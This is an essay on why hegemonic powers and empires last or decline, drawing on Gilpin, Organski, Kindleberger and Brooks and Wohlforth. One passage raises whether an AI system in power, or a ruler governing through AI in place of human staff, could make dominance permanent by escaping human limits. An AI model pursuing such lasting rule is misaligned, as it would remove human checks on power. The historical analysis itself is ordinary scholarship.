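# Why hegemonic powers and empires last or decline, and whether an AI ruler would share their weaknesses

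## Empires, hegemons and the ways their dominance ends

Hegemonic powers and empires are states that dominate other states or peoples. Some last for centuries, while others end within a lifetime. Roman authors discussed the reasons long before Edward Gibbon began publishing his history of Rome's decline in 1776, and historians, economists and political scientists have since added dozens of explanations. They also disagree about what counts as dominance and when it has ended, and some of their disagreements about causes come from these differences in definition.

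### Empire, hegemony and unipolarity

An empire is a state in which one ruling core governs other peoples or territories that are not its equals. In the standard example, second-century Rome, governors from the capital ruled Gaul, Egypt and Syria. Scholars call the core the metropole and the governed territories the peripheries. The political scientist Michael Doyle, as quoted on the website Postcolonial Brittany, counts a state as an empire only if its metropole controls both the internal and the external policy of the periphery. The metropole can do this through intermediaries instead of its own officials. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, define empires by this indirect rule and by a distinctive bargain between the core and its peripheries.

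A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the main rules among formally independent states without annexing them. The United States after 1945 fits. It shaped the monetary and trading arrangements of the non-communist world and stationed troops in many allied countries, but those countries kept governments of their own. (France told the American forces to leave in 1966, and they left. No Roman province could have done that.)

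The distinction between empire and hegemony is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Doyle's *Empires* has a chapter on Athens and Sparta titled "Empire and Hegemony", yet the sociologist Lachmann, in *Hegemons, empires, and their elites*, describes the Athenian empire as mainly an alliance of cities that paid tribute under threat of attack, without direct Athenian rule. A state can also be both at once, as Britain was in the nineteenth century, when it governed India and set many of the terms on which independent countries traded.

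Unipolarity describes a whole state system that has only one great power of the first rank. The usual example is the world after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In 1960 the United States was already a hegemon among its allies, but the system was not unipolar because it had two great powers. Nexon and Wright concluded in 2007 that the United States was, overall, less of an imperial power than it had been during the Cold War. The loss of its main rival had meanwhile raised its standing in the system, so a state's standing can rise while its empire shrinks.

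These distinctions matter because dominance meets different resistance in each setting. Independent states facing a very strong one can balance or bandwagon. Balancing means opposing the strongest or most threatening state, either by forming alliances (external balancing) or by arming themselves (internal balancing), while bandwagoning means siding with it. Prussia balanced in both ways. It rebuilt its army after Napoleon beat it in 1806, then joined Russia against him in 1813. Bavaria bandwagoned with Napoleon in 1805 and received a royal crown for its ruler, but changed sides eight days before the battle of Leipzig in 1813.

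Nexon and Wright argue that inside an empire, divide and rule takes the place of this balancing. If the core has a separate bargain with each periphery, the peripheries have less reason to act together, and the core can hope to face their grievances one at a time. This arrangement is vulnerable because the core must justify different bargains to very different audiences, and what pleases one may enrage another.

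Some historians would rather drop the word "empire" or use it much less. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, cites the historian Susan Reynolds, who objects that the label groups polities with little in common, such as the Roman, Mongol and British empires, and so invites false analogies. Many premodern rulers had nothing like central control of their outer lands; they negotiated, relied on client states, and shared authority in ways that modern maps don't show. In response, Ciliberti adopts a working definition that counts as an empire any political entity that can enforce its laws and consists of one ruling polity and one or more subordinate ones, which excludes federations of equals. This definition is adequate for identifying when and where an empire existed, but much less clearly adequate for explaining why it fell.

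Lachmann argues that Rome and the Ottomans offer few lessons for the United States, because different groups held power in them and fought over different things. Premodern empires rested mostly on armed force, so the insiders who threatened them were men who commanded soldiers. A modern hegemon also has elites who control markets and production but command no troops. If he is right, we can't assume that a recurring cause of decline among ancient empires applies to modern powers without showing that the conditions behind it still exist.

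### Relative and absolute decline

A state declines in absolute terms when it becomes poorer or weaker than it was, and in relative terms when its share of total power falls. Relative decline can happen even while the state grows richer and stronger.

Britain between 1870 and 1914 is the classic case of relative decline. According to a study by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts for the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), British output per person rose 54 per cent, from $3,191 in 1870 to $4,921 in 1913, in dollars adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. American output per person rose 117 per cent, from $2,445 to $5,301. Britain fell from second to fourth place in Crafts's ranking of countries, behind Australia, the United States and New Zealand, without its people becoming any poorer. Its empire was still gaining territory, chiefly in Africa.

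Britain's share of world industry also fell, though estimates differ a good deal on how far. A table in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts the United Kingdom at 22.9 per cent of world manufacturing in 1880 and 18.5 per cent in 1900, while the United States rose from 14.7 to 23.6 per cent and Germany from 8.5 to 13.2. Lecture slides from Rogers State University's *World Capitalism* show a much steeper drop in Britain's share of industrial production, from 32 per cent in 1870 to 14 per cent just before the First World War. The two series cannot be measuring quite the same thing, so splicing them would be a mistake.

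The word "decline" can also mislead. Broadberry (2022) points out in *British Economic Growth and Development* that Britain was still a fairly rich country, with the fifth largest economy in the world, a century and a half after its relative decline began.

### Four endings

Dominance has ended in at least four ways, and a ruler who guards against one of them may still be wide open to another.

An empire can end when outsiders conquer it. Arab armies overran Sasanian Persia, one of the two great powers of its region, in the years before 651, when its last king died a fugitive. But the way an empire ends does not show why it fell. Persia had just fought a ruinous war of more than twenty years against the eastern Roman Empire and then had a series of short-lived rulers, so the invasion, the war and the disputed throne are all possible causes.

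A rival can overtake the leading state without conquering it. Political scientists call the period when a challenger matches and then passes the leader's power a power transition. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain accepted equality in battleships with the United States, its ally in the First World War, after long insisting on having the world's largest navy. Lachmann counts three successive hegemons: the Dutch, the British and the Americans.

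The state can also break up from within. By the end of December 1991, the fifteen republics of the Soviet Union had become separate countries. The union still had a vast army and tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in its last year, but neither prevented the breakup.

Finally, someone can seize control of the central government while the state survives. In the late Roman Republic, Lachmann explains, the government often lacked the money to pay its hired soldiers and left generals to finance their armies from loot. The soldiers were loyal to whoever paid them, and generals used them to make demands on Rome or to take power. The last of these struggles ended in 31 BCE, when Octavian, later the emperor Augustus, defeated his remaining rival at Actium. The Senate permanently lost control of Roman politics. For villagers in Syria or Spain, however, Roman dominance looked much the same as before,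 and it lasted for centuries.

### When one case has two answers

It can be unclear what has to end for an empire to have fallen. In the spring of 1644, a rebel army captured Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to reign there hanged himself. Within weeks, a Manchu army from beyond the Great Wall drove the rebels out and installed its own dynasty, the Qing. The Ming family lost the throne, but the Qing kept the Ming ministries and the examinations that selected officials, and they ruled until 1912. This can be read as a conquest by outsiders that replaced one empire with another, or as a seizure of the centre that violently changed the rulers of a single state.

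Researchers differ on what counts as a single empire. The database that Ciliberti uses treats each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire but joins Rome and Byzantium, its eastern continuation, into one. *The Imperial Curve of Large Polities* (2017), a study of how the territory of 46 societies changed over time, treats China as one polity through all periods and Rome and Byzantium as two. If dynasties are counted separately, the Ming and Qing are two empires of under three centuries each, close to the average in Ciliberti's data, but if they are counted as one state, they last an unbroken 544 years.

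Counting dynasties and counting states are both reasonable, depending on the question. Dynasties are the right unit for studying how long a ruling group can keep its place, but changes of dynasty matter much less to how long a way of governing can hold a territory together. It is a mistake to use a count of states as evidence about ruling groups, or a count of dynasties as evidence about states.

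### Measuring power

Estimating a country's share of total power requires a measure of power. The simplest is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Political scientists have also heavily used the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's share of the world total for six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country with a tenth of the world total for every quantity scores 0.1.

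Both measures rise with a country's size. In Macmillan's table, China and the United Kingdom had almost identical shares of world manufacturing in 1860, at 19.7 and 19.9 per cent. Yet in October of that year a British and French army occupied Beijing, on the far side of the world from home. China had to feed, clothe and police more than ten times as many people from its output, which left far less for ships and guns.

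In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Beckley proposes measuring a country's power by its net resources, meaning what it has minus its liabilities. Those liabilities include what it must spend to keep its own people alive and in order. Good records of such costs rarely go back far, so for long historical comparisons he multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a shortcut. GDP represents the country's size, and GDP per person represents how much of its output is surplus.

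The choice of measure can change the date at which one power overtakes another. In 1870 the United States had about 40 million people and the United Kingdom about 31 million. Multiplying these by Crafts's figures for output per person gives nearly equal GDPs of roughly $98 billion and $100 billion. But Britain was still a third ahead on Beckley's proxy for net resources, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person. By 1913 the United States led comfortably on both measures. It therefore overtook Britain in about 1870 by GDP, and some years later by net resources.

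A similar dispute runs through present-day comparisons of the United States and China. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* objects that CINC showed China drawing level with the United States more than a decade before the article appeared, a result it argues is hard to reconcile with the American navy's continued operations in the South China Sea. It prefers Beckley's approach, which does handle cases like that of 1860 better. But that approach is crude, because there is no theoretical reason to count wealth per person exactly as much as total output, and a poor government that is ruthless enough can raise a large army from a small surplus. All of these measures also describe only what a state could bring to a contest, and leave out how well it is led and whether its soldiers will fight.

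### Was it bound to happen?

Explanations of decline are structural if they attribute it to conditions that would have produced it under most rulers and events, and contingent if they attribute it to particular events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. It can be hard to tell which kind of explanation is right even with good statistics, as in Britain's case.

Crafts describes the dispute over why Britain lost its economic lead. The historian David Landes blamed British businessmen, who he said were slow to take up electricity, cars and organic chemicals. Other critics blamed governments for not protecting or planning new industries, which implies that a different government could have kept Britain in front. The economist Deirdre McCloskey replied that the economy was growing as fast as its resources and the available technology allowed. The historian Roger Middleton observed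 that critics of government inaction had been vague about what governments should have done.

Broadberry accepts part of each side's argument. After 1870 other countries were bound to grow faster than Britain while they caught up, since copying a technique is easier than inventing it. But growing barriers to competition in Britain also slowed its response to new technology. Catching up can explain why the gap closed but not, by itself, why the United States overtook Britain. Explaining that requires either American advantages that Britain could not match, such as richer natural resources, or British failings that better choices might have avoided.

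Historians cannot rerun the nineteenth century with different ministers and businessmen, so they compare states instead. If states with very different rulers keep ending the same way, that supports the structural explanation. The contingent explanation gains support when two similar states diverge after a single battle or death.

Views on dominance in general divide in much the same way. One is that dominance undermines itself, because other states take alarm and ally against the leading power, its commitments outgrow its ability to pay for them, and rivals learn its techniques. The other is that dominance can last, because a strong enough lead discourages challengers and capable rulers can repair what goes wrong. On this view, the powers that fell did so because of particular wars, disputed successions and bad decisions that were not inevitable. People now also ask whether AI could make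 dominance last, because several of the suspected causes of decline are human limits: rulers die, officials look after themselves, and soldiers refuse orders. An AI system in power, or a person governing through AI systems instead of human staff, might escape these limits.

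## The case that dominance undermines itself

People who think that dominance undermines itself mostly point to its costs. A leading state spends heavily on keeping order, other states grow under that order, and eventually one of them becomes strong enough to want different rules. Charles Kindleberger, Robert Gilpin and A. F. K. Organski each developed part of this argument, though the parts fit together less neatly than this summary implies. Kindleberger, an economic historian, started from a period when no state led.

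### Who pays for order

Kindleberger's case was the Great Depression. In 1931 a banking crisis in Vienna spread to Berlin, then to London and New York. According to Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, German banks had deposits in Vienna, London banks had lent to German banks and firms, and investors who saw one big bank fail could not tell which would be next.

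In his 1973 book, Kindleberger argued that the slump became so deep and long because no country kept its market open to goods that others were desperate to sell, made long-term loans abroad when business was slack, and acted as lender of last resort by lending to banks that ran short of cash in a panic. Britain had done all three until 1913 but could no longer afford to by 1929, while the United States could afford to but was unwilling. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, adds that the new Bank for International Settlements tried to raise rescue loans for Austria but was too small, and that the Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe.

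Financial order of this kind is close to a public good, because one country's benefit from it does not reduce another's, and countries that pay nothing benefit too. Public goods are hard to finance, but a single large state might still pay for one. Suppose that stopping a panic costs 10 and brings the world 18, which countries share in proportion to their trade. A state with 60 per cent of world trade gains 10.8, so it will pay the full cost for a net gain of 0.8. The other states gain 7.2 and have no reason to contribute, since the leader will pay regardless. Economists call this free-riding. If the leader's share of trade falls to 30 per cent, however, it gains only 5.4 and will no longer pay alone.

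Political scientists named this argument hegemonic stability theory. By itself, it explains why other countries suffer when a leader weakens, but not why the leader weakens. Explaining that requires the further claim that followers who spend little on maintaining order can put more into their own growth. West Germany and Japan did grow faster than the United States for decades while American forces protected them. But they were also rebuilding from wartime ruin and adopting techniques from elsewhere, so free-riding can't fully explain their faster growth.

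Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version the leader pays for everyone, while in the coercive version it makes the others contribute, so they free-ride much less. He also disputes the assumption that states cannot organise to pay together. In the example above, suppose that the former leader has 30 per cent of world trade and two other states have 25 per cent each. Together the three gain 14.4 from stopping the panic, which is more than the cost of 10. Any two of them gain at most 9.9, which is less than the cost, so none can safely leave the other two to pay. If they split the cost evenly, the former leader gains a net 2.1 from the rescue, up from 0.8 when it was the leader. In Snidal's own models, too, a hegemon's decline can improve the overall result and distribute the gains better. The rescue does depend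 on the three states reaching a bargain in time, which is difficult because panics move fast.

Critics also pointed out that a government can close its market to one country, so open trade is not really a public good. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, judged that the critics had overstated their case. But *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a survey by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, reports Timothy McKeown's finding that the theory's predictions about trade were also poor. McKeown suggested that in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, trade opened when the world was prosperous and closed when it was depressed, whichever country was leading.

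The political scientist Robert Keohane argued that an international order can outlast its hegemon. *After Hegemony* argues that states can even create international rules and institutions without a hegemon if their shared interests are important enough and other key conditions are met, though this is not easy. Maintaining such arrangements is easier than creating them, so they can survive in conditions that would have prevented their creation. Governments that expect to deal with each other for years also have something to lose by cheating. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalls that when he made this case in 1984, he believed the United States had already lost its power to make and enforce the rules of the world economy.

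The euro crisis soon provided a test. In June 2012, Eichengreen and DeLong warned that 1931 was repeating itself, because Germany would not act as hegemon and the European Central Bank did not believe it had the authority to act as lender of last resort. The following month the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, and Spanish and Italian borrowing costs fell. A shared institution had become the lender of last resort, as one would expect from Keohane's argument, though it probably could not have acted against determined German opposition.

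### Gilpin's cycle

*War and Change in World Politics* (Gilpin, 1981) gives the fullest account of why a leading state weakens. Gilpin treats states as if they weighed what they would gain and lose by changing the international system, and he defines power as their military, economic and technological capabilities.

The cycle begins when no powerful state expects to gain by changing the territorial, political or economic arrangements. States grow at different rates, and one that has grown faster than the rest can make changes at lower cost or for greater reward than before. It expands by taking territory or by extending its political and economic influence. The returns diminish as it expands, and it stops when the marginal cost of expansion (the cost of the next step) equals the marginal benefit. For example, its first conquest might bring in 10 a year and cost 4 to hold. Later conquests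 are poorer or farther away, and the state stops when the next one would bring in 6 and cost 6.

At this point the state still profits from what it took earlier. Gilpin claims that this profit then shrinks, because the state's costs of maintaining its position tend to rise faster than its ability to pay.

Protection costs rise partly because rivals copy the leader's weapons and methods, so it must spend more to keep the same margin over them. Soldiers also cost more in a rich society, where young people have better-paid and more comfortable options. Gilpin cites the Romans' resort to mercenaries on their frontiers. Consumption rises too, as ordinary people begin to expect what only the elite used to have and governments spend more on welfare.

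Gilpin divides national income between protection, consumption and productive investment, so spending a larger share on the first two leaves less for investment unless the state can draw on other economies. If protection goes from 5 to 10 per cent of income and consumption from 75 to 78, investment drops from 20 to 12. The economy then grows more slowly, which makes the next increase in costs harder to fund. Gilpin adds that mature economies shift from manufacturing towards services, where productivity tends to grow more slowly, and that people who grew up under their country's dominance come to see it as natural. Paul Kennedy's 1987 thesis of imperial overstretch relies on much the same squeeze on investment.

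Some of the evidence is weaker than the argument needs. Gilpin quotes the economic historian Carlo Cipolla on Spain, where revenue from two major taxes rose more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596. But Cipolla also notes that prices more than tripled over the same period, so the real increase was closer to two-thirds over ninety years. The evidence on debt is stronger. According to *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, Karen Rasler and William Thompson found that the winners of the great wars for leadership owed much of their success to cheap credit, and that victory left them with permanently higher debts. This suggests that the borrowing that helps a state become dominant can later contribute to its decline.

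Gilpin also concedes that protection takes a smaller share of national income in the modern world than it used to, and that Britain and the United States spent a smaller share of their wealth on dominance than earlier powers did. This weakens his case, because if he is right, rising military costs may explain the fall of premodern empires much better than they explain Britain's loss of the lead.

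Gilpin calls the last stage disequilibrium. Territory, prestige and the rules of the system still reflect the old distribution of power, but the real distribution has changed. The leader can make concessions, and Gilpin allows that states might settle the matter peacefully. Through most of history, he argues, they have settled it by hegemonic war, a war that decides which state or states will govern the system. The victors write a peace settlement to suit the new distribution of power, and the cycle starts again under new leadership.

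In 1981 Gilpin thought American dominance was under severe strain after only a few decades. He remarked in a footnote that the Soviet bloc appeared to have an advantage over the capitalist economies, because its governments could hold down consumption in favour of military spending. Ten years later the Soviet Union dissolved without a hegemonic war, and the United States had no major rival. Gilpin had allowed for such surprises by describing his laws as tendencies that other developments can counteract. He gave China and Britain as examples of societies that had renewed themselves, Britain several times in three centuries. Treating the laws as tendencies is a sensible way to write about history, but it means that hardly any single case can count against his theory.

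### Parity and war

Organski's power transition theory, which he first published in 1958, is narrower and easier to check. He pictured the international order as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top and the other great powers below it, some content with the rules and some not. Countries industrialise at different times, and latecomers often grow faster than the leader while they catch up. Organski argued that a major war becomes most likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches parity (equal power) with the dominant state.

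Organski argued that war is more likely when a challenger is nearly as strong as the dominant state, because both can then believe that they would win. A much weaker challenger cannot hope to win, and a dominant state has little need to fight for an order that already suits it. Many balance-of-power theorists had instead expected evenly matched states to deter each other. The challenger's dissatisfaction also matters, because a challenger that likes the existing rules gains little by overturning them. This is one explanation for why Britain and the United States did not fight as the Americans pulled ahead.

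A modest difference in growth rates can let a challenger catch up with a leader within a working lifetime. If the leader's power starts at 100 and grows 2 per cent a year, a challenger that starts at 40 and grows 5 per cent a year will draw level in about 32 years.

| Year | Leader | Challenger | Challenger as share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 10 | 122 | 65 | 53% |
| 20 | 149 | 106 | 71% |
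| 30 | 181 | 173 | 95% |
| 32 | 188 | 191 | 101% |
| 40 | 221 | 282 | 128% |

Suppose a leading power starts with a strength of 100 and grows 2 per cent a year, while a challenger starts at 40 and grows 5 per cent a year. They are equal when 100 × 1.02^t = 40 × 1.05^t, which gives t = ln(2.5) / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 31.6 years. By then the leader is 87 per cent stronger than when it started, so it has declined only relative to the challenger.

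The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If the challenger grows 4 per cent a year, it reaches parity in about 47 years, and at 3 per cent it takes about 94. If it grows 5 per cent a year for twenty years and then slows to the leader's 2 per cent, it reaches 71 per cent of the leader's power and stays there. Fast-growing economies usually slow down as they get richer, so anyone who projects a date for parity is mostly guessing when the slowdown will come.

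### The tests

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured the power of the leading contenders since the mid-nineteenth century by gross national product and compared them in pairs over periods of about twenty years. They treated two states as equals if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's power. They set out to explain the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars.

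This gave them twenty observations. In ten, the two contenders were either unequal, or equal with neither overtaking the other, and none of these led to war. In the other ten, the contenders were equal and one was overtaking the other, and five of these led to war. The observations are not fully independent, because a single world war puts several pairs of states at war at once.

Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, applied power transition theory to the years from 1648 to 1815. Organski had confined the theory to the industrial age, when states gained power mainly through growth at home. Kim dropped that restriction by counting allies, so a challenger could reach parity through alliances as well as growth. He estimated each state's strength from its army, population and navy. As the weaker side went from about 15 per cent of the stronger side's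 power to full equality, the probability of war rose by about 34 percentage points.

That is a large effect, but Kim advises caution about the statistics. He split wars between coalitions into pairs of states, with ten pairs for 1800 to 1815 alone, and says the states' decisions were not independent of one another. He also left out Sweden, the Ottoman Empire, Austria and Prussia because he lacked comparable naval figures, though the last two were among the main belligerents in Europe's great-power wars of the eighteenth century.

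*The War/Hegemony Debate 2* recounts how Charles Doran and Wes Parsons fitted curves to nine great powers' shares of total capability between 1815 and 1975, then looked at 77 cases in which a major power started a war. These wars were more likely to become extensive if the state that started them was at a turn in its own curve, especially if its rise or decline had just begun to speed up or slow down. Goldstein was sceptical of the method and thought parts of it ad hoc. If the result holds, governments become dangerous when their prospects suddenly change, which need not coincide with parity.

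Goldstein also describes work by Raimo Väyrynen, who found no wars between major powers during the phases he classed as hegemonic decline, 1872 to 1892 and the years after 1973. How seriously this damages the theory depends on his dating of the phases. He classed the years after 1892 as the ascent of the next hegemon, which puts the First World War in a phase of ascent. But Britain was still losing ground to the United States and Germany throughout those years, so the war could just as well be placed in a phase of British decline.

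The best-known count is in *Destined for War* (2017), where the political scientist Graham Allison listed sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Allison found that twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe after 1990. Allison called the danger Thucydides's trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta.

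Steve Chan and other political scientists have criticised Allison's choice of cases. Several of them involve no transition of the kind Organski had in mind. Japan's economy was perhaps a fifth the size of America's when it attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, and its leaders knew they would lose a long war. The Soviet economy never came close to matching the American one either, so the Cold War, which Allison counts as a peaceful case, provides little evidence about what happens when two powers reach parity.

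The list probably also misses peaceful cases, since historians write far more about rivalries that ended in war. Allison includes Japan's challenge to China and Russia around 1900, but not China's peaceful overtaking of Japan as Asia's largest economy in 2010. Adding four such peaceful cases would reduce the share that ended in war from 75 to 60 per cent. The count is a useful reminder that such rivalries have often turned violent, but it depends too much on which cases are included to estimate how likely the next one is to do so.

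### What would refute the view

The view combines several claims, and different evidence would count against each. Kindleberger's claim would fail if open markets and emergency lending regularly survived the decline of the state that had provided them. Organski's would fail if dissatisfied challengers reached parity and fought no more often than states of very unequal power. To test this fairly, researchers have to measure dissatisfaction before a war begins, because if they infer it from the war itself, no result could disprove the theory.

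Gilpin's claim needs a time limit, because without one a defender can always reply that the decline has not come yet. There would be good reason to doubt the claim if a dominant state held its position for several generations while it kept investing and spent a steady or falling share of its income on protection.

Every past hegemon lost its place, but this is limited evidence that dominance undermines itself, because there have been very few hegemons and scholars disagree on which states count. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* compares their lists. Immanuel Wallerstein counts the Dutch, the British and the Americans, while George Modelski starts with Portugal and counts Britain twice, once after 1713 and again after 1815. If Modelski is right about Britain, at least one leader weakened and then recovered its position, which counts against the view that decline is irreversible.

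A state in first place also can only keep its rank or fall. Even if dominance did no harm, wars, bad luck and ordinary differences in growth would eventually put another state on top. Evidence that dominance undermines itself would have to show that leaders lose ground faster than states of similar size and wealth that never led. Neither the war tests nor Allison's count makes that comparison.

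## The case that dominance can last

Through the 1990s most specialists expected American dominance to be brief. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it a "unipolar moment", and Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, predicted that new great powers would soon restore the balance. The political scientist Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. Gilpin and Organski had described leaders who eventually face a challenger that finds it worthwhile to compete. Wohlforth replied that competing isn't worthwhile for anyone if the lead is large enough.

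### A lead too large to oppose

According to balance-of-power theory, a leading state meets more opposition as it grows stronger. But Wohlforth and his later co-author Stephen Brooks argue that past some threshold, each further gain by the leader makes opposition harder and so less likely.

*World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2008) uses figures for 2006 to show how expensive it could be to match American military power. The United States spent $529 billion on its armed forces, while the other six major powers spent a combined $277 billion, and four of those six (Japan, Germany, France and Britain) were American allies. To match American spending alone, China and Russia would have needed nearly 15 per cent of their combined GDP. The United States was spending about 4 per cent of its own GDP, down from an average of nearly 10 per cent between 1950 and 1970. That fall does not fit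 Gilpin's expectation that the burden of protection would rise.

These figures use market exchange rates, which exaggerate the gap because soldiers and weapons cost less in China and Russia. But even if their money had bought twice as much, the two would have needed to spend more than 7 per cent of GDP to close it. A better objection is that a state can resist the leader near its own coast without matching it worldwide. Brooks and Wohlforth accept this, but their claim is about global opposition.

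An alliance against the leader would spread the burden of opposing it, but each member would prefer to leave it to others. Kindleberger's followers thought such free-riding would weaken a leader, whereas here it would help one. Free-riding is harder when the alliance needs every member, but then the leader can break the alliance by buying off or frightening just one of them.

Allies also have to agree on a strategy and on who decides it. NATO managed this during the Cold War partly because the United States was far stronger than the other members and paid much of the cost. A coalition against the United States would have no such member. In 2006, for example, the European Union's economy was larger than the American one, but all its member states had to agree to any decision on defence.

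A state could instead arm itself, but this would alarm its neighbours first. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, point out that China, Russia, Japan and Germany could not build forces to rival America's without becoming an immediate threat to the countries around them. Those countries would arm in response, and might well ask the United States for help. The United States has an ocean on either side and weak, friendly neighbours. Napoleonic France and the Soviet Union were close to the states they frightened, and specialised in large armies, the kind of power best suited to seizing land.

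Brooks and Wohlforth add that past coalitions tried to stop a state from becoming dominant, whereas a coalition today would have to overthrow one that already is. They know of no precedent for that. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on their own account no modern state had held such a position before, so there were no failed attempts to overthrow one either.

Brooks and Wohlforth's argument also concerns deliberate opposition, but a country can catch up with the leading power without meaning to oppose it. The United States, for example, did not industrialise in order to overtake Britain. Dartmouth's *The Once and Future Superpower* (2016) reports their later reply that economic growth no longer turns into military power as directly as it once did. Modern forces depend on decades of accumulated research, and in 2004 the United States spent about seven times as much on military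 research as Japan, Germany, France and Britain combined.

The claim has become more modest over time. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) concede that China now contests the seas near its shores and that the United States has less freedom to act alone, but they still rank the United States well ahead. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to them, agrees that the United States is the strongest country but denies that the system is still unipolar.

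### Promises of restraint

Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, offers a different reason why other states might not resist. He argues that weaker states fear both that a leader will dominate them and that it will abandon them. The leader can reduce both fears by binding itself to institutions, which means accepting rules on how it uses its power, consulting its allies and committing to defend them. In return, they accept its leadership. The leader gives up some freedom of action but spends less on forcing others to comply, and the rules it helped to write may still benefit it after its lead has shrunk.

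The bargain depends on whether others believe the leader's promise. Suppose a small state gains 10 from joining the leader's order if the leader keeps its word, loses 30 if the leader exploits it, and gains nothing by staying out. Joining is then worthwhile only if the state puts the chance of betrayal below one in four. If the state can limit its possible loss to 10, perhaps by keeping its own army, it can accept a chance of up to one in two.

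A very strong state has trouble making such a promise credible, because nobody can punish it for breaking its word. Ikenberry argues that the character of American government, as well as treaties, helps solve this problem. In a democracy, foreigners can watch policy debates and lobby policymakers, and policy usually changes slowly. Conduct also matters. When France told American forces to leave in 1966, they did, which showed other allies that the United States would accept a refusal.

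This argument is in some tension with Wohlforth's. A larger lead makes the leader harder to oppose, but it also makes it harder to believe that the leader will restrain itself. If Ikenberry is right, allies should start hedging against a leader that ignores its own rules, even if its strength has not changed.

Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that restraint matters this much. In 2003 they began a paper meant to show that institutions and the need for legitimacy set strong limits on American policy. They abandoned it because they could not make the case, and the failed attempt led to *World Out of Balance*. They still recommend restraint because they think a state that ignores others' concerns will get less voluntary help later, but they do not think a coalition would form without it.

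Monteiro objects more narrowly, in *Unrest Assured*, that Ikenberry's mechanism can't show that unipolarity as such is stable. The mechanism depends on what the United States is like, and the institutions Ikenberry describes date from the early Cold War, when there were two great powers. A dictatorship with the same lead might have no believable way to commit to limits on its power.

### Power that brings more power

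Gilpin's cycle depends on diminishing returns to expansion. The case for lasting dominance is strongest where returns increase, so that each gain makes the next one easier or larger.

Conquest can leave a state stronger for its next war. Suppose a state with a strength of 100 has five neighbours with 60 each, who do not help one another. Each war reduces the attacker's strength by 20, and each conquered neighbour adds 30, after subtracting the strength needed to hold it. The attacker's strength rises to 110 after the first war and 150 after the fifth, when no neighbours remain. If holding the land took more strength and each conquest added only 15, the same five wars would leave the attacker at 75. Rome's victory over Macedon in 168 BCE brought in so much treasure that the Republic stopped collecting its direct tax on citizens. Qin went further and conquered all its main rivals, founding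 the first Chinese empire in 221 BCE.

Gilpin's argument and this one can both be right about the same state at different times. Conquest may pay for itself while rich neighbours are nearby and stop paying once only poor or distant ones remain. If the state has absorbed every serious rival by then, it can stop expanding without being overtaken, though it still has to govern what it took.

A dominant power also benefits from issuing the currency that others use. Traders prefer a currency that other traders already accept, so each new user makes it more useful to the next. The issuing country can usually borrow more cheaply. If this lowers the interest rate by half a percentage point, a government with public debt equal to a year's GDP saves half a per cent of GDP every year, or an eighth of a military budget of 4 per cent of GDP. Technical standards work in a similar way. A firm that adopts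 the common standard can sell to everyone who already uses it, and whoever owns the patents behind it collects fees.

The leader can also use its place in trade and finance to put pressure on other countries. They depend on the American economy more than it depends on them, which Brooks and Wohlforth call asymmetric interdependence. If a country sends a fifth of its exports to the United States and buys a hundredth of American exports, a break in trade hurts it far more than it hurts the United States. But using this leverage often gives others a reason to find different suppliers, customers and banks. Issuing the world's main trading currency doesn't guarantee continued economic leadership either. Sterling still held that position decades after the American economy had outgrown the British one.

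Finally, a dominant state may be able to stop rivals while they are still weak. The political scientist Barry Posen, whom Brooks and Wohlforth quote, calls American military dominance at sea, in the air and in space "command of the commons", and argues that it lets the United States cut adversaries off from outside help. Slowing a rival's growth early can delay its rise by decades. The imaginary challenger drew level in about 32 years by growing at 5 per cent a year, but it would take about 74 years if the leader cut the challenger's growth to 3 per cent after the first ten years.

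A dominant power has difficulty knowing which countries to stop. Most fast-growing countries never become rivals, and acting against all of them would be expensive and would make enemies. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BCE, more than half a century after Carthage had lost its overseas empire, and it is doubtful whether the city was still a threat.

Followers can also add to a leader's power. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), the political scientist Randall Schweller writes that disturbances stay local when states balance against a strong power, but small changes cascade when states bandwagon, or join the stronger side. Each state that joins the leader then gives the next one more reason to join. A cascade can also work against the leader. In 1947, the American statesman Dean Acheson feared that the loss of Greece would lead to the loss of other countries.

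### Lasting without being peaceful

Wohlforth expected a unipolar world to be peaceful because no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership, and the leader could settle most quarrels among lesser powers by taking a side. Monteiro accepts that there can be no war between great powers when there is only one, but he thinks other wars become more likely.

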